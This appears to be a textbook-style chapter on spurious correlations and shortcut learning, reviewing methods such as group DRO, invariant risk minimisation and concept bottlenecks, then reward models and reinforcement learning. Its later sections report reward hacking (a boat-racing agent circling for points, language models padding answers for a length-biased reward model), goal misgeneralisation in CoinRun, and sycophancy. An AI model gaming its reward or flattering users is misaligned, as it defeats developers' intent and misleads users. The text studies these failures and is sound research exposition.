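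Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found evidence of such mixed features in another network trained on ISIC images. Some units responded only to the patch and some only to the lesion, but others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when one was present. A new last layer can increase or reduce the influence of a mixed unit, but it can't separate the two responses. The evidence comes from maps of the image regions that activate each unit, and Le and colleagues warn that these maps may be inaccurate.

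They also supplied the missing counterexamples by adding patches to 60 malignant images, then retrained the last layer on a small set balanced across the four groups.

| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Part of the change probably comes from the different share of malignant images, not from the patches. Only 12% of the original training images were malignant, compared with half of the retraining images, so the new layer would be more likely to classify any lesion as malignant. This would explain why accuracy fell so much for benign lesions without patches.

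More surprisingly, the retrained network did best on images with patches, whether the lesion was benign or malignant. In both the retraining and the test data, the benign images had real patches, while the malignant images had patches that the researchers had added digitally. The network may have learned to tell real patches from added ones, in which case the artificial counterexamples introduced a new shortcut. Le and colleagues did not test for this. Adding patches digitally to benign images as well would show whether the network was using that difference.

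## Marking which features matter

Le and colleagues had to alter images to give their network an example of a patch beside a malignant lesion. A marker can supply similar information without changing the examples. It may identify an example's group or source, name the concepts present in it, or outline the part of a picture that contains the evidence. For language models, an instruction can also serve as a marker. The average loss does not depend on any of these markers, so each kind requires a training procedure that uses it.

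### Group labels

Suppose the bank labels every loan with its group, the combination of channel and outcome. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, is the method Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. It replaces the average loss with the largest group loss. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$, training looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

In the loan table, the largest group error is 100% for the broker rule and 10% for the burden rule, so group DRO selects the burden rule. No rule based on these two facts can have a largest group error below 10%. If the four groups were weighted equally, the channel would carry no information about default, so the average group error would be at least 10%. The largest group error is at least as high as this average.

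In practice the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starting with equal weights. At each step it raises the weights of the groups with high losses,

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

and then adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The number $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1, the losses are simply error rates, and the model follows the broker rule for ten steps. Each small group then has $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times the weight of each large one. Once the model switches to the burden rule, all four groups have the same error and the weights stop changing. The burden rule remains the best choice unless one pair of groups has more than nine times the weight of the other. In the original records, that ratio was 19 to 1 in favour of the large groups.

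The result here is the same as with balancing because the four groups are equally difficult. If one group is harder than the rest, group DRO gives it extra weight, which can increase the total number of mistakes. If the debt reading were wrong for 40% of the 25 direct borrowers who defaulted, the bank would have to reject about 23% of direct applicants with light readings, chosen at random, to minimise the highest error rate in any group. The error rate among the defaulters would fall from 40% to 31%, but the rate among the 475 sound direct borrowers would rise from 10% to 31%, and the total number of mistakes would nearly double.

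A large network can also memorise the counterexamples, after which the largest group loss is close to zero and no longer guides training. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0%, the result of ordinary training, to 76.9% with ordinary settings. A strong penalty on large weights, which made memorising harder, raised the method's accuracy on the worst group to 84.6%. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a chosen constant. This gives more weight to small groups, where a low training loss is weaker evidence of good performance on new examples.

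### Environment labels

Designers may not know which feature is spurious but still know where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses each example's environment, such as its hospital or year. The intended features should have the same relation to the label in every environment, while spurious relations should vary. Training therefore looks for features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

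Suppose the bank's 1,000 loans include 500 from each of two branches, and half the loans at each branch default. The best score for a single feature is the logarithm of the odds that it predicts correctly.

| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Channel matches outcome | 99% | 91% |
| Best score for the channel | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Reading matches outcome | 90% | 90% |
| Best score for the reading | 2.2 | 2.2 |

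One score for the reading suits both branches, but no single score for the channel does. Checking this condition exactly is difficult for a large network, so the usual method adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\| \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model's score, $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier $w$ is fixed at 1, and the gradient with respect to $w$ measures how quickly the loss in one environment would fall if the designers rescaled the scores for that environment alone.

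With the channel as the only feature, ordinary training on the combined records gives a score of 2.9, which is too cautious for the first branch and too confident for the second. The squared gradients sum to about 0.028 for the channel and zero for the reading. Because the channel has the lower total loss, 0.40 against 0.65, the burden rule has the lower penalized loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 9. If the channel had matched the outcome 95% of the time at both branches, the penalty would have been zero for both rules and the environment labels would have been useless.

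In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski reported two results that lowered expectations for the method. They analysed a model with several spurious features whose averages vary between environments. For linear classifiers, the method is sure to find the invariant solution only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, a classifier that uses spurious features can satisfy the method's condition and have a lower loss than one that doesn't. For nonlinear models, they constructed a solution that has almost zero penalty but behaves like an ordinary classifier on data that differ enough from the training environments. A low penalty is therefore poor evidence that a network has dropped the spurious features.

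The other result was experimental. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for generalising to new environments on seven image datasets, using the same network and tuning effort for each method. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them, including invariant risk minimisation. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because designers have no data from the new environment to guide the choice.

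The datasets may account for part of this. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite Salaudeen and colleagues' argument that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their spurious correlations still hold in the test data. But that argument doesn't answer Rosenfeld and colleagues' objection to the method, which is about the condition itself.

### Concept labels

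A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates a set of human-chosen concepts from the input, $\hat c = g(x)$, then predicts the label from those estimates alone, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used such models to identify bird species from attributes such as wing colour, and to grade arthritis from signs that doctors look for in knee X-rays. The concept labels in the training data mark which features matter. Since the background of a bird photo is not one of the concepts, it should not affect the predicted label. A user can also correct a wrong concept estimate and see how the prediction changes.

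In practice, unintended information can leak through. The first stage usually produces a probability for each concept, and the exact value can carry more than the concept. Suppose the bank's only concept is a heavy debt burden, and the first stage outputs these values:

| Applicant | Broker | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy burden | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Light burden | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Every answer is correct when rounded to yes or no, but a flexible second stage can recover the channel from the second decimal place and apply the broker rule. If both stages train together, the loss on the final label rewards the first stage for encoding the channel this way. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that such leakage can occur even when the two stages train separately, because a probability can reflect other features of the input without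 anyone intending it.

Rounding the concepts before the second stage prevents most of this leakage. It also exposes gaps in the list of concepts, because accuracy falls when the model can no longer use leaked information to make up for missing ones. But rounding doesn't ensure that the first stage has learned the concepts. A network could learn to predict webbed feet whenever it detects water, which would be right in most Waterbirds images, including those where the feet are hidden. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found that the image regions behind a concept prediction often had no clear connection with the concept.

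### Highlighted evidence

Another kind of marker shows which parts of the input contain the evidence. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked annotators to mark irrelevant parts of the input and penalised the model for being sensitive to them. They measured sensitivity by the *input gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly.

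In the bank example, suppose the score is $w_r r + w_c c$, where $r$ is the debt reading and $c$ is the channel. The gradient with respect to the channel is $w_c$, so marking the channel as irrelevant adds $\alpha w_c^2$ to the loss. A large $\alpha$ pushes $w_c$ towards zero. Unlike an ordinary penalty on large weights, which favours easy features, this penalty does not apply to $w_r$.

Marking regions by hand is slow, but a program that creates synthetic images can record which pixels it changed. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this record, the *provenance* of each pixel, as the marker. For Waterbirds, they started from an existing method in which an image generator replaces the surroundings of a bird according to a written prompt. They compared each image with its edited version and set a mask $M$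 to 1 where the pixels had stayed nearly the same and 0 where they had changed. The added penalty is

$$\alpha\,\big\| (1-M)\odot \nabla_{x} f_y(x) \big\|^2$$

where $f_y$ is the score for the correct class and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Only gradients in the edited region count.

Accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with the edited images alone, and 80.7% with both the edited images and the penalty. On two other datasets, where the background was less misleading, the penalty added less than one percentage point. Nagano and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, so the gain for waterbirds on land could be larger or smaller than the average gain.

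The benefit seems to depend on marking the correct area. In a related task, the researchers trained a network on images made by pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another, then tested how well it located birds in ordinary photographs. The correct mask raised accuracy from 62.3% to 65.1%. A random mask lowered it to 60.5%, and penalising gradients over the whole image lowered it to 61.1%. Enlarging or shrinking the marked area by 30% lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by less than one point, so the mask doesn't have to be exact.

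A small input gradient shows only that small changes to the background have little effect. The network may still respond to a complete change from land to water. Marking a region also cannot separate two features that occupy the same pixels. In the breast scans that Won and colleagues selected by magnet strength, the spurious signal presumably covered the whole image, including the tumour, so outlining the tumour would not have excluded it.

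### Inferring the markers

If no one has supplied markers, a program can try to infer them. Just Train Twice repeats the examples a first network got wrong, in effect treating each mistake as a label for a counterexample. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead looks for what the examples a network got wrong have in common with those it got right.

Their method starts with a trained network and a set of images it has not seen. For each class, it collects the images that the network assigns to that class, rightly or wrongly. The network may classify both a landbird over water and a waterbird over water as "waterbird". The method then searches the network's learned features for a small number of directions that are enough to produce the shared answer. Since the images belong to different classes, these directions probably capture something that doesn't define the class, which in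 this case would probably be the water.

In the second stage, the method retrains only the last layer, minimising

$$\lambda\,\frac{L_{\text{images}}}{L_{\text{shortcut}}}$$

The ratio is the loss on the full features of the images divided by the loss when the network receives only the part of those features that lies along the shortcut directions. It falls when the network predicts correctly from the full features and when the shortcut alone becomes a poor predictor.

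The table gives worst-group accuracy. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays whose groups depend on patients' race and gender. Zheng and colleagues assumed that no group labels were available, so they balanced the classes for the comparison with last-layer retraining.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Last layer, balanced classes | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
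| CelebA | 45.6% | 40.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 60.4% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.0% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 68.3% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

Last-layer retraining alone achieves most of the improvement over ordinary training, and CelebA is the only dataset where ShortcutProbe adds more than four points to that improvement. On CheXpert, even penalizing random directions gave a better result than no penalty, so some of the benefit doesn't come from finding the shortcut. The method also depends on having images the network wasn't trained on. It barely helped when applied to training images from Waterbirds, because the network already classified nearly all of them correctly and left few mistakes to learn from.

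Like Just Train Twice, ShortcutProbe goes wrong if the first model relied on the intended feature. The bank's false alarms would then be sound borrowers with mistaken heavy readings. True defaulters also have heavy readings, so the method would train the model to ignore those readings.

### Why the records alone are not enough

Other methods share this weakness. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that without environment labels or some further assumption, no algorithm can in general tell invariant features from spurious ones. To illustrate the argument, here are two possible histories of the same 1,000 loans, again from two branches of equal size. At each branch, among loans with the same outcome, the errors in the reading are independent of the channel.

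| | First branch | Second branch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1: reading matches | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| History 1: channel matches | 99% | 91% | 95% |
| History 2: reading matches | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| History 2: channel matches | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The stable feature is the reading in the first history and the channel in the second. When the bank merges the two branches and discards the branch names, both histories produce the same proportions of every combination of reading, channel and outcome. An algorithm that receives only the merged records has to treat the two histories alike, so it can't pick out the stable feature in both.

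Every method that infers markers therefore relies on an assumption. Just Train Twice's assumption is plausible when the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. Complete environment labels aren't always necessary, however. Lin and colleagues show that a date or location for each example can be enough, under two main conditions. The extra information must divide the data into parts where the spurious relation differs, and it must not improve the prediction once the intended features are known. In the first history, the branch name meets both conditions. In the second, it would lead an algorithm to keep the channel, which is the stable feature there, though the bank may not want to use it.

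### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Most published tests of these methods use datasets with at least dozens of counterexamples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five methods with far fewer. Eight of its nine image datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images each, with only eight training images and two validation images in each of the smallest groups. The ninth had 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size naturally correlates with maturity. All the methods started from the same networks, which had already learned to rely on the spurious feature through ordinary training.

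Two of the five methods were last-layer retraining and group DRO. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use labels for the spurious feature to find the direction that represents it inside the network. P-ClArC removes that direction from the features, and RR-ClArC penalises the gradient along it. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates altered images that change the network's answer and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data as a counterexample, with its original label.

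The figures below are averages over the nine datasets, with correct labels for the spurious feature wherever a method needs them.

| Method | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

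The ranking partly reflects the design of the test. Bender is one of the inventors of the winning method, and that method's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The other methods had no such teacher. In most cases, last-layer retraining had to use 32 training images, and the network usually classified these perfectly already, so little loss remained to correct. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 372 images. Group DRO also started from a network that had already fitted the data, although designers normally use it from the start of training. Even with its advantages, the winning method lowered worst-group accuracy on one set of tissue slides from 42.1% to 36.2%.

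The study's results on obtaining group labels do not depend on that ranking. Delzer and Bender tried to infer the labels with a tool that groups images by which regions influenced the network's decision. For four of the nine datasets, they could not get usable labels. In portraits where gender was the spurious feature, the tool grouped the images by background colour instead. On some tissue slides, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. It worked reliably only on simple synthetic squares, where someone still had to draw the clusters by hand.

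Choosing a model's settings was just as difficult. When a group has only two validation images, a model's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time will get both images right a quarter of the time. In one experiment, the setting that looked best on the validation images was clearly not the best on the test images. A designer with a handful of counterexamples may gain more from collecting more of them for validation than from using a more elaborate training method.

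### When a proxy is worth keeping

The methods so far aim to make the system ignore spurious features. But a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can stand in for a cause that is missing from the data, and in that case discarding it loses information. Zuo and Wang work out when it is better to keep such a proxy.

In one example, the outcome is $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}$, where both causes have a variance of 1. The data include $C_2$ but not $C_1$. For a lender, $C_2$ might be a borrower's debts and $C_1$ a lack of savings. A third quantity, $X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}$, has no effect on the outcome, but adding $C_2$ to it gives a noisy measurement of $C_1$.

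Leaving aside the noise in the outcome itself, a predictor that uses only $C_2$ has an average squared error of 1, because it misses $C_1$ entirely. A predictor that also gives $X$ a weight of $\beta$ has an error of

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^2 q$$

where $q$ is the variance of the noise in $X$. If $q$ was 1 in training, the best weight is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. At a new branch where $X$ is noisier, the error grows, but it doesn't exceed 1 until $q$ is above 3. If the average of the missing cause has also moved by $m$ since training, dropping the proxy lowers the error only when

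$$q > \frac{2-\beta}{\beta}\,(1+m^2)$$

A change in the missing cause therefore makes the proxy more useful. With $m = 1$, the noise variance would have to exceed 6. The condition covers only accuracy, so a lender might still have to drop a proxy that stands in for race.

A fixed decision to keep or drop the proxy will be wrong at some branches, so Zuo and Wang train a selector to decide for each environment. It uses summaries of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations, and needs no outcomes from the new environment. They tested it on two years of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as an environment and predicting rentals from four weather measurements. The selector's mean squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four. A method that keeps only features with a stable relation to the outcome found none, so it predicted the average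 every time and had an error of 47.4. A model that adjusted all its weights to each day's weather had the lowest error, 30.4. On a second task, predicting incomes in different US states, the differences between the selector and ordinary regression were too small to mean much.

The selector also faces a version of Lin and colleagues' problem. Suppose $X$ becomes more variable at a new branch. If this is because borrowers' savings have become more unequal, $X$ now carries more information about the outcome and the lender should keep it. If it is because clerks have started recording $X$ carelessly, $X$ carries less information, and with enough added noise the lender should drop it. Here both changes can produce the same distribution of $C_2$ and $X$, so no amount of data on new applicants can distinguish them. Repayment outcomes from the new branch could, because $X$ would still track losses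 if savings had become more unequal, but would track them less closely if clerks had become careless.

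## Rewards and human preferences as signals

Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a score. A program called an *agent* observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Training makes actions more likely when more reward than usual followed them, and aims for the policy with the highest expected total

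$$E\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The agent also produces its own training data, since its actions determine which situations it meets next.

### A wrong reward and an ambiguous one

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent gets reward for something other than the intended concept. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

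*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is correct. If two goals earn the same reward everywhere in training, the reward can't determine which one the agent acquires. The agent may then skilfully pursue the wrong goal once it meets a situation where the two call for different actions.

Measuring the reward after training can help tell the two failures apart. The boat would still score well because the score is at fault, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal would score badly. Fixing the first failure requires a different reward, and fixing the second requires different training situations.

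### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end.

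The researchers repeated the training with the coin placed at random 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. At 2%, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level about a third as often as at 0%, and they did so even less often as the share rose. Agents also died or got stuck more often when some coins were placed at random, perhaps because finding a coin takes more skill than running to the right.

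Counterexamples made up 5% of the bank's loans, and the best predictor still followed the broker. In the coin game, 2% made a large difference, probably because the agent can see the coin clearly. The coin earns the full reward in every level, so going for it is the best policy as soon as any coins are out of place. The counterexamples also don't need to cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

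Much of this failure may not show in an agent's score. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level still got it in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly, often because the coin was on its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

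The agents hadn't quite learned to reach the end of the level either. Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running through it in all 114 trials where it got that far. So the actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward.

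Moving right is a very simple policy, which may be why training found it. Two other games in the study show different kinds of ambiguity:

- An agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and nearly always went to the star. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.
- Another agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Picking up keys happens more often than opening chests, so it may have been the easier goal to learn.

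### Searching for levels that expose the wrong goal

Someone had to know that the coin's position was the problem before they could fix it by placing coins at random. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a method that automatically searches for levels that reveal such problems.

A theorem shows that ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place when few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese lies in one corner in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns $1-\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha$ is 1%, this policy is within 0.01 of the maximum reward, so training that stops at that margin may end with it. The theorem doesn't predict which policy a given network will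 learn, and the CoinRun agents did much better than the worst case.

The alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the policy gets. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, then

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A second program chooses levels to maximize this regret, while the agent trains to minimize it. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 1 in any solvable maze with the cheese elsewhere, so the second program keeps supplying those mazes until the policy changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best at this game is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels.

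Choosing levels by regret resembles group DRO, but no one has to label the groups. It also avoids favoring levels that can't be solved. A maze with no route to the cheese gives every policy zero reward, so choosing by lowest reward alone would always rank it as the worst level, even though the agent would learn nothing from it. Its regret, however, is zero.

In simple grid worlds, training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralisation, and the regret-based methods were more robust. They still failed sometimes, because real training only approximates the game in the theorem. The method also assumes that designers can create levels that distinguish the intended goal from a spurious one, and that the reward is correct in those levels. These assumptions are reasonable for a game or a simulator, but the first fails in a setting such as bank lending, where designers can't create new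 borrowers.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

No game score exists for a helpful answer to a question. Developers of language models therefore show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* to the choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

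A reward model scores each response to a prompt, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to choose one response over the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, while a response that scores 1 higher has a 73% chance of being chosen and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Developers then use the scores as rewards to train the language model.

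This is the logistic loss again, applied to the difference between two answers, so a reward model can learn shortcuts too. Suppose a reward model has a rough reading of which answer is more accurate, which matches people's choices in 70% of pairs. The longer answer is the chosen one in 80%. If the two signals err independently, the best weights are

$$\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85 \quad\text{and}\quad \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

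When the shorter answer looks more accurate, the model still predicts a 63% chance that people will choose the longer one.

This problem does occur in preference training. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, cite two studies from 2024 for cases in which models learned only to make their answers longer. They also cite an automatic evaluation that corrects for length. Without such a correction, a judge that scores long answers higher can make a model seem to have improved when it has only learned to write longer answers.

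A shortcut does more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier. Only chance brings a classifier inputs on which its shortcut fails, but a language model trained against a reward model can produce many of them. If the reward model learned to favor longer answers from comparisons in which no answer exceeded 400 words, the language model may write 2,000 words, because each extra sentence raises the score. This padding is reward hacking, since it exploits a spurious feature that the reward model has learned.

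### When people prefer the wrong thing

A reward model may learn to favor long answers because good answers tend to be longer, or because people prefer long answers even when they are no better. More careful comparisons could fix the first problem. In the second case, the labels are wrong, so a reward model that fit them perfectly would reproduce the error.

Human comparisons can favor a confident style for two reasons. People who know a subject often write confidently, so confidence can correlate with accuracy in the comparisons. A person who can't check a claim may also choose the more confident answer because it sounds better informed, even when it is wrong and the hesitant answer is correct.

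*Sycophancy* is agreement with the user's view whether or not the view is right. If users judge the answers to their own questions, hold a mistaken belief in 20% of cases, and always prefer the answer that agrees with them, agreement matches their preference every time and correctness matches it 80% of the time. Like the home-nursing records, these data contain no counterexamples, here cases where a user prefers an answer that contradicts their view, so the developers would need judgements from people who know the right answers and have no stake in the user's opinion.

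### Pairs that differ in one respect

Developers can also construct comparisons whose correct label they already know. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses two kinds, one of which pairs answers that differ mainly in one intended quality, such as factual accuracy, and labels the answer with more of it as better. This is the same idea as editing a film review to reverse its verdict.

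Such an edit can change other things by accident. For example, correcting an error may add a sentence, so that accuracy and length rise together. The second kind of pair is therefore labelled a tie. To make one, the method takes two answers to the same question and pairs them with an unrelated question that neither addresses. A reward model that rewards bullet points in themselves will prefer the answer with more of them, and the tie label penalises that preference. The model can still learn to reward bullet points in an answer that addresses the question.

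The Bradley-Terry model can represent a tie as a target probability of 50%. In the invented example above, suppose the developers add one tie for every ordinary comparison, and the two answers in each tie differ only in length. The best weight for length falls from 1.39 to about 0.57. The weight for accuracy falls less, from 0.85 to about 0.77, so when one answer is longer and the other is more accurate, the more accurate one now scores higher.

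The ties correct for any difference they contain, even one nobody has named. The preference pairs are harder to build because someone has to list the intended qualities first, and a quality missing from the list gets no pairs of its own. If a language model writes the altered answers, patterns in its writing can also become a new artefact, as the digitally added patches may have in the skin images.

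### Imitation and preference training compared

Developers can also use chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the language model to reproduce the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses both. It puts the quantity

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

in place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. Training therefore raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad on each single answer.

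Shuieh and colleagues compared the three methods on training data with spurious features. They planted a pattern in either 10% or 90% of the data, fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on a wider range of problems. Some patterns were irrelevant tokens, such as a date that appeared in every correct answer and no incorrect one. Others narrowed the training set, for example to sums with answers between 1 and 5. The table gives accuracy at 10%, then at 90%, averaged over the three models.

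| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, a set word in correct solutions | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic, answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text, a date in correct answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a text, answer only in the last 70% | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
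| Questions on a text, "no answer" always chosen | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods suit arithmetic and supervised fine-tuning suits questions about a text. But the methods already differ with the planted pattern at 10%, and the study has no condition without the pattern, so the differences may have little to do with spurious features. On two tasks that required following instructions about wording, accuracy was close to zero under nearly every condition, so those results are weak evidence about any method.

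The changes from 10% to 90% are more informative. Irrelevant words and dates made almost no difference. The worst losses came from training sets in which the chosen response was always "no answer". With those sets, DPO lost 2.5 points and supervised fine-tuning lost 35.7. DPO may be more robust, or it may just have changed the models less, since supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate nearly seven times as high and went through the data three times instead of once.

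The tests also measured only whether answers were correct. A model that learned to add a needless date to every answer could still have scored full marks, so the small changes in the first and third rows don't prove that the models didn't learn the pattern.

### Random rewards that seem to work

These comparisons judge a training signal by the accuracy it produces. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how misleading that can be. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's final answer to a mathematics problem and pays for correct ones. They then replaced the correct rewards with worse ones, including rewards assigned at random. The first version of Shao and colleagues' abstract gives these gains for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of problems:

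| What the reward paid for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| Correct format | 13.8 |

A random reward, which contains no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Such rewards often produced no gain with Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models.

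Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the training algorithm. For each problem, the algorithm compares a group of the model's answers, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. With random rewards, these increases and decreases should cancel out. But the algorithm also uses *clipping*, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108%, so clipping never blocks increases in its probability, but does block decreases below 72%. Overall, this reinforces whatever the model already does most often.

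One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to reason by writing code without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. So training may have made a useful existing habit more frequent without teaching the model any mathematics.

Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The random-reward gains also largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards produced clear gains, while random and incorrect rewards made little difference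 or gave small, unstable improvements.

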